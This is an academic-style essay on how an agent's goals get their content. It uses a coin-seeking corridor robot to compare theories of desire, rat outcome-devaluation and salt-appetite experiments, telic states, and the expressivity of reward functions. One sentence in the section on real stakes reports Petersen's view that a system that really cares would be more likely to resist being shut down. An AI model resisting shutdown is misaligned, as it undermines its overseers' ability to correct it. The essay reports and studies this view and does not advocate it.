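People's desires raise the same difficulties. Someone who wants cherries may have some slipped into their bag without noticing, which will not make them more likely to repeat what they were doing at the time. Chandler mentions the desires to be cremated and for one's distant descendants to prosper. The person is dead by the time such a desire is fulfilled, so their behaviour cannot change. Conversely, Shojaeenejad describes a fake chocolate with the taste, smell and crunch of real chocolate. Eating it may end a person's desire for chocolate and reinforce buying the fake without fulfilling the desire, which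 was for real chocolate.

Settled estimates matter especially for artificial learners. Once the robot's estimate for the last step has reached 1, a coin produces no prediction error, so nothing changes. Whyte could answer that the coin would still reinforce rolling right if there were room for improvement. But if an engineer has frozen the weights, no outcome can reinforce anything. On Whyte's account, the frozen robot seems to have no goal, although it still heads for the end of the corridor.

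Some goals also persist after they are achieved. Reinforcement learners can learn to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and after each success they still have the same task. Papineau gives the human example of salted peanuts, where eating some tends to make people want more.

Whyte's own solution was to count only outcomes that would still end and reinforce the desire however much the agent's perception improved. Someone with better perception would notice the cherries in their bag and could tell fake chocolate from real. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that this is circular, because what counts as an improvement depends on what the person wants. Finer perception might also change the desire. For example, someone with a more sensitive palate might become fussy about the acidity of cherries.

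The repair does not make coins the object of the robot's goal either. A better camera would help the robot distinguish discs from coins, but the discs would still bring reward. We would call a counter that rejected the discs better only if we already assumed that the robot's goal was to get coins.

Shojaeenejad proposes starting instead with *immediate desires*, which are for the agent's own experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Real and fake chocolate both produce that taste, so both fulfil the immediate desire, and the fake is no longer a counterexample. Shojaeenejad then uses these desires to explain a first set of beliefs, and those beliefs to explain further desires, including one for chocolate itself.

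If the robot has no experiences, the nearest equivalent is the reward signal. Its most basic goal would then be to receive reward, and it would expect that something at the end of the corridor will bring reward. It could have a further goal of getting coins only if it also had states that represented the difference between coins and other things that bring reward, and a robot that stores only value estimates has no such states.

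Building up from basic desires has its own difficulty, which Chandler raises against Whyte. Suppose that the robot can also recharge at the right-hand end, and that the same belief guides it there both for coins and for power. Whyte says that a belief is true in whatever circumstances would fulfil *any* desire that it combines with. We would therefore need to know which outcome each goal is for before we could work out the belief's content. If the belief served only one goal, we could work out its content from that goal, but the belief would then not help to explain any other goals.

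Shojaeenejad's version goes in stages, so it might avoid this by explaining a belief through the immediate desires it serves and leaving the rest for later. The first beliefs would then need the right contents before the theory considered most of what the agent uses them for. Chandler also points out that acting on true beliefs at least occasionally brings about much more than a person cares about. For example, a true belief about where the coin is helps the robot reach the coin, but it also helps wear down the robot's wheels.

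### The effect a desire exists to produce

Function-based accounts can directly exclude worn wheels. Papineau argues in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that a desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. That purpose depends on why past selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type. Selection need not be genetic. For example, a pigeon may press a bar in order to get food because earlier presses brought food.

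Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, explain how learning can be a kind of selection. A rat has many dispositions, and getting food for pressing a lever makes its disposition to press more likely to operate than the others. Earlier presses play the role that ancestors play in natural selection, although they all belong to the same rat.

Wearing down the robot's wheels did not help bring reward, so it is not the goal's purpose. But reaching the end, meeting an object, getting a counter reading and receiving reward could each be its purpose, just as several effects of the frog's snap could each be the purpose of the snap.

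Human desires raise a similar difficulty, because natural selection ultimately favours whatever helps to pass on genes. Papineau nevertheless holds that people want things like warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream. When people decide what to do, they aim at shorter-term results that have usually gone along with passing on genes, rather than choosing the action most likely to pass them on. By the same reasoning, the robot's goal could be to reach round yellow things, even though training favoured that goal because of the reward.

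This comparison with people is a good one if training has only connected the robot's camera to its wheels, because then nothing in the robot keeps track of reward. But if the robot estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, it is more like an imaginary animal that works out which action will leave the most descendants. Papineau allows that such an animal is possible, but suspects that limited mental capacities kept humans from working that way. So two robots with the same training history and behaviour might have different goals, round yellow things for one and reward for the other.

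Function-based accounts define goals by their history, so a robot keeps its goal when engineers freeze its weights, and copies can inherit it. Goals that nobody has achieved are harder to explain. The runner who never gets a place in the Boston Marathon has a desire that has never produced its intended effect. Papineau can say that selection favoured the ability to form such desires. But that ability produces many desires, so the theory still has to explain how each new one gets its own purpose.

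### What an agent treats as a reward

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder bases desire on a different part of learning. In his theory, which Tan explains and defends in *Can machines have desires?*, to desire something is to treat it as a reward. This means that representing it as having come about tends to produce a learning signal, which in people and many other animals is a release of dopamine.

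The signal can change sensory processing as well as behaviour. In one experiment that Tan describes, researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated the neurons that release dopamine. The rats' hearing areas reorganised and became better at processing the tone's frequency. This did not happen when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors in those areas.

Tan argues that pleasure and action are common effects of desire but do not define it. In one study, people with a history of heroin addiction could get an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did so for doses of morphine as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. This is good evidence that people can treat something as a reward without enjoying it, but it does not count against the action-based theory, since the participants acted to get the drug.

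Tan challenges that theory with Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers. These creatures cannot move or act, but they feel delight when the sun comes out and despair when clouds gather. They seem to want sunshine. A defender of the action-based theory can answer that they only wish for it. Tan replies that when people discover they can act on a wish, their beliefs change but their favourable attitude stays the same.

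Tan then applies the theory to a reinforcement learner that balances a pole on a cart. One part of the program, the critic, estimates the reward for moving the cart each way, and another part, the actor, uses the estimates to choose a direction. The program learns from the prediction error. Tan concludes that the program treats the reward as a reward in Schroeder's sense, and so can plausibly have desires.

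That does not show that the program wants the pole to stay up. On Schroeder's theory, the program would have to represent the pole as upright and use this representation to help produce the learning signal. If the simulation sends the program a number, the program might produce the same learning signal without representing the pole at all. The same is true of the corridor robot, whose counter sends a 1 whatever the camera shows. The theory therefore suggests that the robot's goal is reward, or at most a counter reading.

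The designers could change this by removing the counter and giving the robot a reward of 1 whenever a state in its own camera system classifies the object in front of it as a coin. The learning signal then depends on what the robot represents. A disc that triggers the state brings reward either way, but it satisfies the goal only if the state represents round yellow things rather than coins. Which outcome the goal is for now depends on the state's content, which a theory such as Dretske's or Buckner's would have to determine.

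Schroeder's theory concerns what the agent is now disposed to treat as a reward, not its past training or future corrections. But Tan relies on Shea's theory to explain why the program's states represent anything, and Shea's theory requires a history of selection or learning.

Freezing the robot's weights is a problem for this theory too, because the robot no longer learns from reward. Tan notes that severe Parkinson's disease can destroy the dopamine cells that help produce action and leave a patient completely paralysed. This suggests that people need their reward system to act voluntarily. But engineers can switch off learning in an artificial learner and leave its behaviour intact. A frozen robot that still steers around obstacles to reach the end of the corridor seems to have a goal, and the reward-based theory has difficulty explaining why.

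### One state as both forecast and goal

All these accounts of desire treat the goal as a separate state, but the simplest robot may have a single state that both predicts an object and makes the robot roll right. Millikan calls states with this double role pushmi-pullyu representations. In her example, a hen that finds food makes a call that represents where the food is and directs the chicks to come and eat.

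Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* explains how Millikan's theory determines the two contents. The descriptive content is the condition that explains how the consumer has succeeded in performing its function. For the chicks, that condition is the presence of food near the hen, because going to her has helped them when food was there. The directive content is the effect that the representation has the function of producing in the consumer, in this case that the chicks come and eat. The robot's state would represent that there is something ahead for the counter to register, and would direct the wheels to take the robot there. If the end of the corridor is empty, the forecast is incorrect and the goal is unsatisfied.

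Artiga objects that this reasoning makes *every* representation both descriptive and directive. In Millikan's theory, every representation has a consumer, and some condition explains the consumer's success, so the representation has descriptive content. It also has the function of getting the consumer to do something, so it has directive content too. Yet Millikan and others who accept the double role think that some human states only describe and others only direct. They had also hoped to explain how these states developed from simpler ones with both roles.

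This consequence is especially awkward for goals. Suppose the robot has a goal of getting coins, and its goal state has succeeded in the past because there were coins to get. The theory then seems to imply that the goal state represents that there is a coin. If the robot also correctly expected the corridor to be empty, its goal would contradict its expectation, yet people often want things they know are not there.

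One reply is that a state is directive only if it is closely connected to a particular response. Against this, Artiga imagines beavers that respond to a tail slap differently, some hiding, some fleeing, some guarding the burrow and some attacking the predator. Millikan can still say that the slap represents danger, because danger explains why each response was useful. But to identify danger as the common condition, she must first specify which responses count. Artiga concludes that the slap still has the function of producing a certain set of effects, and so still has directive content.

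It is doubtful that this is much of a directive. A goal needs satisfaction conditions, and almost anything a beaver did after the tail slap would satisfy an instruction to hide, flee, guard the burrow or attack. Artiga accepts that the directive content may be less definite in such cases. A robot that used one map for many tasks might therefore have a state that was almost purely descriptive. This does not explain purely directive states, however, because the success of a state that directs behaviour still depends on some condition.

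A defender could also restrict the double role to simple representations. Artiga replies that this requires an objective difference between simple and complex states that explains why complex ones have only one kind of content. Millikan sees a continuum from chemical messengers in the body to human thought. She also gives both roles to some sophisticated remarks, such as telling a child that "we" don't eat peas with our fingers.

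Artiga leaves open whether to give up pushmi-pullyu representations or to revise the rest of the theory. The argument does not apply to theories such as Neander's, which base content on a state's producer rather than its consumer.

### Preferences written as expectations

*Active inference*, part of a research programme based on the *free energy principle*, combines goals and forecasts in a different way. Mann and Pain explain that, according to its proponents, living things maintain themselves by making their sensory states less unexpected, partly by acting on the world. When modellers apply this idea to decisions, they commonly represent an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent then acts as though it expected the outcomes it prefers.

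In the corridor, the designers might assign a probability of 0.9 to sensing an object at the end of a run and 0.1 to sensing nothing. The *surprise* of an outcome o is −ln p(o), so an object has a surprise of about 0.11 and nothing has a surprise of about 2.30. If rolling right leads to an object in 99% of runs, its average surprise is

0.99 × 0.11 + 0.01 × 2.30 ≈ 0.13

Rolling left never leads to an object, so its surprise is 2.30, and the robot rolls right. Full models add a term favouring actions that reduce uncertainty, but this term makes no difference here if the robot already knows the corridor.

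The designers could restate the robot's original rewards in this form by making the probability of each outcome proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. The action with the lowest average surprise is then always the one with the highest average reward.

That makes it doubtful that the preference is an expectation in the ordinary sense. The robot needs a separate forecast that rolling right leads to an object 99% of the time. If the designers empty the corridor for good, the robot should revise this forecast because it is now wrong. But the probability of 0.9 that represents the preference should stay the same as long as the robot prefers objects. If the robot revised that probability to fit what it found, it would come to prefer an empty corridor merely because it had got used to one. The preference therefore has the direction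 of fit of a goal, although it takes the form of a probability in the model.

Mann and Pain argue that any system that maintains itself in the way the principle describes has a function in Millikan's sense, and that its signals can have both descriptive and directive content. If so, a function-based account could determine which outcomes such a system's goals are for. But the mathematics alone defines the robot's preference only over what it senses, so a disc that produces the same sensory state as a coin satisfies the preference equally well.

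## Anticipated outcomes and what they are worth to the agent

An agent's preferences can change even if it learns nothing new about what leads to what. Someone who has just finished a large lunch still knows that the bakery sells bread, but no longer has a reason to go there. This suggests that a goal refers to an outcome that the agent anticipates from its action and values given its present needs. On this view, past rewards matter mainly because they taught the agent what its actions lead to. Psychologists have tested this idea by training rats and then changing what an outcome is worth to them.

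### Taking away an outcome's value

Anthony Dickinson and colleagues developed the standard test, *outcome devaluation*. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes its usual form. In separate sessions, rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenters then give them unlimited access to one of the foods until they have had enough. Finally, the rats get both levers together for the first time, and neither delivers anything. They typically press more on the lever for the food they are not yet tired of.

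Because the levers deliver nothing in the final test, the rats cannot discover by pressing that one of them now leads to a food they don't want. Each lever's cached value, which sums up past rewards, is as high as it was at the end of training, so a rat relying on cached values would have no reason to prefer either lever. To choose as they do, the rats must have stored which food each lever produces.

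The effect is reliable. In *Striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons differentially control the encoding and updating of goal-directed learning*, rats chose between two levers for 7.5 minutes and clearly favoured the lever for the food that was still valuable (F(1,22) = 37.57, p < 0.001). For part of that time, the experimenters used light to silence certain neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, but this made no detectable difference.

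Many researchers treat sensitivity to devaluation as part of the definition of a goal-directed action. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* gives the two classic criteria: the action must depend on the current value of the goal and on the causal link between the action and its outcome. Experimenters test whether the action depends on this link by weakening it, for example by also giving the rat the food when it does nothing.

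A devaluation test can also show how finely a goal distinguishes between outcomes. Suppose the corridor robot drops coins into one bin and discs into another, and an object is worth something to it only while the bin for that object has room. After training, the designers fill the coin bin for the first time and put a coin at the right end of the corridor and a disc at the left end.

| What the robot has stored | What it does once the coin bin is full |
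|---|---|
| A high cached value for rolling right | rolls right to the coin |
| That round yellow things lie at both ends | has no reason to prefer either end |
| That a coin lies to the right and a disc to the left | rolls left to the disc |

Only the third robot behaves as though one of its goals had been to get coins, as distinct from discs. This is better evidence than its rolling right during training, when all three robots behaved alike. However, the test cannot distinguish coins from counterfeits that the robot would put in the same bin.

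After extensive training, animals often keep working for a food that has been devalued. The usual explanation is that the action has become a habit driven by cached values. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that long training may instead make the animal's representation of the outcome less specific, so that a cue that once called up watermelon now calls up only something juicy and pleasant. If watermelon then makes the animal ill, the vaguer representation keeps its appeal. On this explanation, the animal still anticipates an outcome, but the object of its goal has become *pleasant food* rather than *watermelon*. Both explanations fit simple devaluation results, so an animal's persistence doesn't prove that it anticipates nothing.

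### Learning what an outcome is worth

Defenders of learned value have a strong reply to the devaluation experiments. They can agree that the rat anticipates a particular food but argue that the rat must learn from experience what that food is worth in each state of need.

Bernard Balleine tested this in 1992. According to *Animal emotion*, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for one of two unfamiliar foods, protein pellets or a starchy solution. Balleine then made some of them hungry and tested the rats with no food available. The hungry rats pressed no more than those that were not hungry. Rats that had earlier eaten the new food while hungry did adjust their pressing, which suggests that the rats without this experience did not know how good the food would be when they were hungry.

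*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports the same result for thirst. Hungry rats learned one action to get pellets and another to get sugar solution. When the experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats took the action for the solution more often only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty.

This weakens the contrast between present needs and past rewards. The rat's choice depends on what it needs now, but it estimates an outcome's worth by remembering what the outcome was like when it was in the same state before. The reply may even apply to the standard devaluation test. Dayan and Berridge point out that animals often go on eating when they are nearly full, so a rat may already have learned that food is worth less in that state. A better test would use a need that the animal has never had.

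### A lever that predicted salt

Laboratory rats have normally never gone short of salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this fact to test 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came out with a different sound and was followed by sugar solution. A third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received.

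After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the brain signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared (p = 0.038), then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day (p = 0.012). Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. When the rats later tasted the salt, they licked their lips instead of gaping in disgust. Several days after their salt balance had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

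Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever's appeal did not come from a stored value. Every earlier experience with the lever had been unpleasant, so any average of those experiences was negative. The rats also had no memories of how salt tasted when they were deficient in it. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have stored what the lever predicted, a salty taste, separately from how bad the taste had been. The brain could then work out the worth of a salty taste from the body's present condition.

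Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009). Leaving out later rewards, the present pull of a cue is

r + log κ

Here r is the learned value and κ is a factor that reflects the present state of the brain and body. If that state is the same as during training, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and the learned value is unchanged. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and deficiency raises κ to 100, the pull becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6, and the rat approaches. The formula doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. For κ to differ between them, the brain must have learned which lever goes with salt, which is why Dayan and Berridge emphasize the identity of the outcome.

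### How far the salt result reaches

The need in this experiment was new, but the rats probably did not have salt as a goal when they gnawed the lever. The metal was not salty, and pressing it had never brought salt. A cue can come to attract some of the behaviour that suits what it predicts. The rats had not mistaken the lever for salt, either. Dayan and Berridge mention hungry rats that had learned to expect food when another rat arrived. They greeted and groomed the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

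Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which rats newly short of salt failed to choose actions that would have obtained it. The rats in the devaluation experiment chose an action for its outcome, but may have relied on memories of what that outcome was worth. Although Robinson and Berridge's rats needed no such memories, they were not choosing an action as a means to an outcome. So neither experiment alone shows an animal choosing an action because of an outcome whose worth it has newly worked out.

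Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, offers an explanation of both results that relies mostly on learning. In his model, one part of the brain learns to predict bodily events, such as a salty taste. An older part, consisting of inborn circuits, responds to those predictions according to the body's condition. One such circuit makes the rat's learned prediction of salt attractive when its body lacks salt.

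Byrnes suggests that these bodily predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds. In the thirst experiment, the rat had to press, walk to the dispenser and open a flap before it could drink, so the inborn circuits received no useful prediction when the rat was deciding whether to press.

Balleine's 1992 study provides good evidence for this. Rats that had trained while hungry still pressed the lever often when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap to look for food. The flap was one step from the food, and the lever was several steps away. The smell of food behind the flap might also have explained the difference, but a later experiment confirmed that a change in need affects the last steps more directly than the earlier ones.

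Another reply keeps the reward learner and changes the reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives an ordinary learner a *drive function*, which tracks how far the body is from its balanced condition, so salt is rewarding when the body lacks it. This explains why salt tastes good to a rat that needs it, but a learner that only cached values would still have to taste the salt before the lever became attractive. To match Robinson and Berridge's result, the learner would also have to store that the lever predicts salt.

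Even if all these replies are right, a state can still steer behaviour through a particular outcome, and not only through a sum of past rewards. The replies also show that memory, inborn circuits and present need all contribute to the outcome's value. What a goal refers to depends more on which outcome the agent anticipates than on where that outcome's value comes from.

### Goals that decide which situations are the same

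So far the outcomes have come ready sorted into pellets, sugar and salt. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose that an agent's goals do the sorting. They start with *experiences*, which are sequences of observations and actions, such as seeing a lever, pressing it and tasting sugar. Because the world is uncertain, a way of behaving leads to a whole probability distribution over experiences. A goal g is a preference ordering over such distributions. If the agent prefers neither A nor B, the two are equivalent for that goal, written A ∼g B. The agent's states are then the groups of equivalent distributions:

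S_g = Δ(H) / ∼g

In this formula, Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, and dividing by ∼g puts equally good distributions in the same group. Amir and colleagues call the groups *telic states*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

In the opening example, hungry people see objects as edible or inedible, while cold people sort the same objects by whether they give warmth. Suppose an agent can pick up bread, hot soup, a blanket or a stone.

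| Object | When hungry | When cold | When both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot soup | good | good | best |
| Bread | good | bad | middling |
| Blanket | bad | good | middling |
| Stone | bad | bad | worst |

When an agent groups outcomes by how well they meet its needs, the groups depend on which needs it has. A hungry agent groups bread with soup because both feed it, while a cold agent groups bread with the stone because neither warms it. If both needs matter equally, there are three groups: soup, which meets both needs; bread and the blanket, which meet one each; and the stone, which meets neither. Bread and the blanket are grouped together even though they don't resemble each other.

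The same idea gives a measure of how far the agent is from what it wants. Suppose that the hungry agent picks objects at random, so that it gets food half the time, and that it would like to get food 90% of the time. The *telic distance* is the smallest divergence between its present distribution of experiences and any distribution in the desired group:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

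The larger this distance, the less likely the agent is to reach the desired results by luck, and learning means reducing it. If the agent learns to pick food 80% of the time, choosing bread and soup equally often, the distance falls to about 0.04. If the agent then becomes cold, and it picks soup 40% of the time and the blanket 10% of the time, it gets warmth only half the time. Its distance from being warm 90% of the time is 0.37, the same as if it had learned nothing.

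In the standard set-up for reinforcement learning, the designer lists the states first and adds rewards afterwards. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) give the example of a chess learner that receives a description of the board and then a reward of 1, −1 or 0 for a win, a loss or a draw. The list of positions would be the same if the aim were to lose. They think this suits games better than animals, whose goals affect what they need to notice. Someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to notice which taxis are free.

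They trace their approach to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that only particular things and sensations are real, and that people group them under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Various objects count as cups because someone can drink from them.

A defender of the standard approach could list the four objects as states and then merge those with the same reward, which would give the same groups. The disagreement is about whether the groups are built from a more basic list. Amir and colleagues do not avoid that problem entirely, since the agent must be able to perceive a difference between bread and a blanket before it can group them according to its goals. In an earlier version of the proposal (2023), they accept that they must explain observations and actions instead of states, and suggest that goals may shape perception too.

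The researchers also applied the framework to rats that chose between two wells after smelling an odour. The wells differed in how much sugar solution they gave and how soon. The researchers scored each sequence of trials using weights for large versus small amounts, short versus long delays, and right versus left choices, and looked for the weights that best fitted each rat. Amount and delay mattered more for the real rats than for simulated rats that chose at random. This method can estimate a goal from behaviour, but only within a family of goals that the researchers chose in advance. The results are not strong evidence that the rats' goals created their states.

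The proposal helps clarify the corridor case. If the robot is indifferent between coins and discs, they belong to one telic state, and the robot's goal is to get either one. If it prefers coins, they belong to different states. But the robot's behaviour in training fits both possibilities. Because the framework takes the robot's preference as given, it does not explain what makes one of them correct.

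As in active inference, the agent's preferences concern only its own experiences, so a perfect counterfeit would satisfy a robot that seeks coins as well as a real coin would. People often want things they will never experience, such as prosperity for their distant descendants.

### Goals made of simpler goals

Some philosophers think that a preference ordering is not enough for a system to have real goals, because something must also be at stake for it. A program could rank a million outcomes without any of them making it better or worse off.

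*Desire homuncularism* (Petersen 2025) develops this thought from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who changed his mind late in his career and came to think that a genuine mind must consist of parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. Dennett drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who looks for the origin of purpose in physical processes that keep each other going. In the simplest case, two processes that would each soon exhaust themselves slow each other down, so both last longer. More elaborate purposes develop from such processes, and living things persist through the work of their parts, unlike a rock, which persists because it is hard.

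Petersen claims that complex desires about the world have to be built out of simpler desires. He compares a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but the club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because those aims are a compromise among what the members want. In Petersen's terms, the members' motives make up the club's goals, whereas the employees merely serve the corporation's goals.

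He then argues that goals of this kind refer more firmly to the world. Someone could make the corporation's single aim appear satisfied by altering figures in a spreadsheet. To deceive the club, they would have to deceive each member about something different. Dennett had made a similar point about beliefs, arguing that a thermostat with several kinds of sensor represents temperature more richly than one with a single metal strip.

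On this view, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has a very rich model of the game but a very simple goal. A single measure of success drives all its play, and no part of it wants anything. Petersen borrows Keith Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means concerned with wanting.

How easily a robot with several needs can be falsely satisfied depends on how it combines them. Suppose the corridor robot has to collect coins, keep its battery charged and stop its motors from overheating. If a program adds the three readings into one score and maximises it, one fault in the score is enough to make every need appear met. If each need has its own controller, and the controllers compete to steer the wheels, all three controllers have to go wrong to produce the same result. If each controller independently has a 10% chance of a false reading,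 all three will go wrong together only 0.1% of the time. The advantage shrinks if they all depend on the same camera or wiring.

This argument supports independent checks better than it supports parts that care. A robot with only one goal could check a coin by its colour, its weight and the sound it makes when dropped, and would also be hard to deceive. A robot with three separate needs may have only one crude sensor for each. An accurate battery gauge does not tie its goal any more firmly to coins.

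The comparison with the club has a similar problem. Deleting the battery reading from the combined score would change what the robot pursues, much as losing a member changes the club. Petersen can answer that the battery reading does not want anything, but then the argument depends mostly on Deacon's account of what wanting is, and less on the number of parts.

### Goals that keep the agent going

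Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also start from self-maintenance, but they locate it in the organisation of behaviour as well as in the body. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on that pumping. Function therefore depends on how the organism works now, not on how its ancestors evolved. On this account, as on Nanay's, Swampman would have functions as soon as he existed.

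Behaviour can maintain itself in a similar way. Each time a habit is exercised, it strengthens the connections that produce it. Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. Only a web of habits that depend on one another gives an agent an identity to preserve, and that identity is its most general goal. Particular goals branch out beneath it.

They describe a goal as an attractor, a condition towards which behaviour tends, but they recognise that this definition is incomplete. If an agent's goal were simply wherever it ends up, the agent could never fail, and every animal's ultimate goal would be to die. Error becomes possible because goals serve other goals. Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. There is none in the refrigerator, the pantry or the nearby shop, but a café has some. Each failure is evident from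 the guest's next action, which is to try another way of reaching the same end.

To count as goal-directed, behaviour must therefore begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances or switch to another method, and end suitably, with the agent succeeding and moving on, trying again, or giving up for a reason. Blind repetition does not qualify. The goal need not be achievable. A migrating bird may still head for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and a musician may train for a concert hall that no longer exists. Theories that rely on what a desire has achieved have more trouble than this account with the runner who never gets a place in the Boston Marathon.

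AlphaGo meets part of this standard. When an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and it stops when the game is over. But winning or losing has no effect on whether the program keeps running. It does not pursue a win as a means to any further goal of its own, so on this account it probably has no goals in the full sense.

A robot with several needs could come closer. Suppose the corridor robot has to pay for its electricity at a charger that accepts coins and rejects discs. It now needs coins to charge, and it needs charge for everything else it does. If it arrives with a disc, it cannot charge and has to look for something else. The disc is then a failure by the robot's own standard and not just by the designers'. None of the rewards in the original corridor could make it one. But the content is still only as precise as the charger. If the charger also accepts metal washers of the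 right size, a washer serves the robot as well as a coin. Papineau's rule led to the same kind of result for the counter.

### The functionalist reply

*Functionalists* hold that a state is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. They can accept much of this. Petersen himself says that his requirement is functional and that nothing in principle prevents a machine from meeting it. If goals need parts that work to keep themselves and one another going, engineers could try to build such parts. On this point, he and the functionalists disagree only with people who think goals require living tissue.

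A functionalist can also ask why the stakes have to be real. Suppose someone secretly connects the robot's charger to the mains, so that the robot can no longer run out of power and nothing depends on the coins. The robot does not detect the change, and it continues to look for coins, reject discs and try other routes when something blocks its way. It would be strange if the new power supply had removed its goal.

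Barandiaran and Rama can say that the robot still has its goal, since their bird keeps its destination after the breeding ground is no longer useful. But then the robot's goal depends on how its behaviour is organised, not on whether it would actually come to harm. There would be equal reason to attribute the goal to a second robot that was organised the same way but had never needed the coins. Someone who thinks goals require stakes could reply that the first robot's organisation arose because coins once kept it running, but this appeals to history, which Barandiaran and Rama wanted to avoid.

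Real stakes may matter more for other questions. Petersen thinks a system that really cares plausibly has interests, and so perhaps some moral standing, and that it would be more likely to resist being shut down. A machine without such interests might still have a state that is about coins, provided it anticipates coins, tells them apart from discs and changes its plans when it has only a disc.

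## What a reward function says

Amir and colleagues take an agent's preferences as given, but designers who train an artificial learner have to write those preferences down, usually as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step the learner might take. Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences, which have a form (*syntax*) and a meaning (*semantics*). They propose that rewards are the syntax of a goal and that the goal's meaning is a preference ordering over policies, the rules by which an agent could act.

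### Rewards as syntax, preferences as meaning

Two sentences can differ in form but describe the same event, as "Rex chased the cat" and "It was the cat that Rex chased" do. Reward functions can differ in the same way. If an engineer doubles every reward, every policy's total doubles, but the ranking of the policies stays the same. Abel and Ho propose that two reward functions mean the same thing when they rank policies in the same order. The value of a policy, which combines its rewards over time and over possible results, is also part of the syntax. A value of 4.3 has meaning only in comparison with the values of other policies.

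One reason to separate form from meaning is that goals combine more easily than behaviours do. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can pursue two goals. One is to get a large cheese and a small blue one on one side, and the other is to get the large cheese and a small pink one on the other side. Averaging the best routes for these goals might send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a route.

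Abel and Ho sometimes describe the meaning of a goal as the best behaviour and sometimes as the whole ordering of policies. Two reward functions can agree on the best behaviour but rank the other policies differently. Suppose a robot can take a coin, wait, or roll down some stairs. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 make taking the coin best. So do rewards of 1, −1 and 0, but these rank rolling down the stairs above waiting. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) argues that the whole ordering matters in practice because training cannot always find the best policy.

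### A goal that no present-step reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether rewards can express every such preference. They studied *Markov* reward functions, in which the reward depends only on the present step. In the simplest kind of task they considered, a designer divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses this division if it gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have divisions that no Markov reward function can express.

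Two situations and two actions are enough to prove this. Suppose a trolley carries the robot back and forth between stations X and Y, whatever the robot does. At each station, the robot presses either a red or a green button. The designers accept the two policies that use different colours at the two stations and reject the two that use the same colour at both.

The buttons have no effect on the trolley, so every policy visits the stations equally often. Let x and y be the numbers of visits to X and Y, with later visits discounted. Writing V(red, green) for the value of pressing red at X and green at Y, we have:

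V(red, green) = x·r(X, red) + y·r(Y, green)

V(green, red) = x·r(X, green) + y·r(Y, red)

V(red, red) = x·r(X, red) + y·r(Y, red)

V(green, green) = x·r(X, green) + y·r(Y, green)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The sides are equal, so no choice of rewards can work. Suppose the designers give a reward of 1 for red at X and for green at Y, and 0 otherwise. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts at X, the policy (red, green) has a value of 10, but the equally acceptable (green, red) has a value of 0, the lowest of the four.

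A reward function can express some divisions between acceptable and unacceptable policies only if the acceptable ones may differ in value. Suppose the designers accept every policy except pressing green at both stations. A reward of 1 for each red press gives the three acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one a value of 0. But if the designers want the three acceptable policies to be equally good, the equation makes the fourth equally good too.

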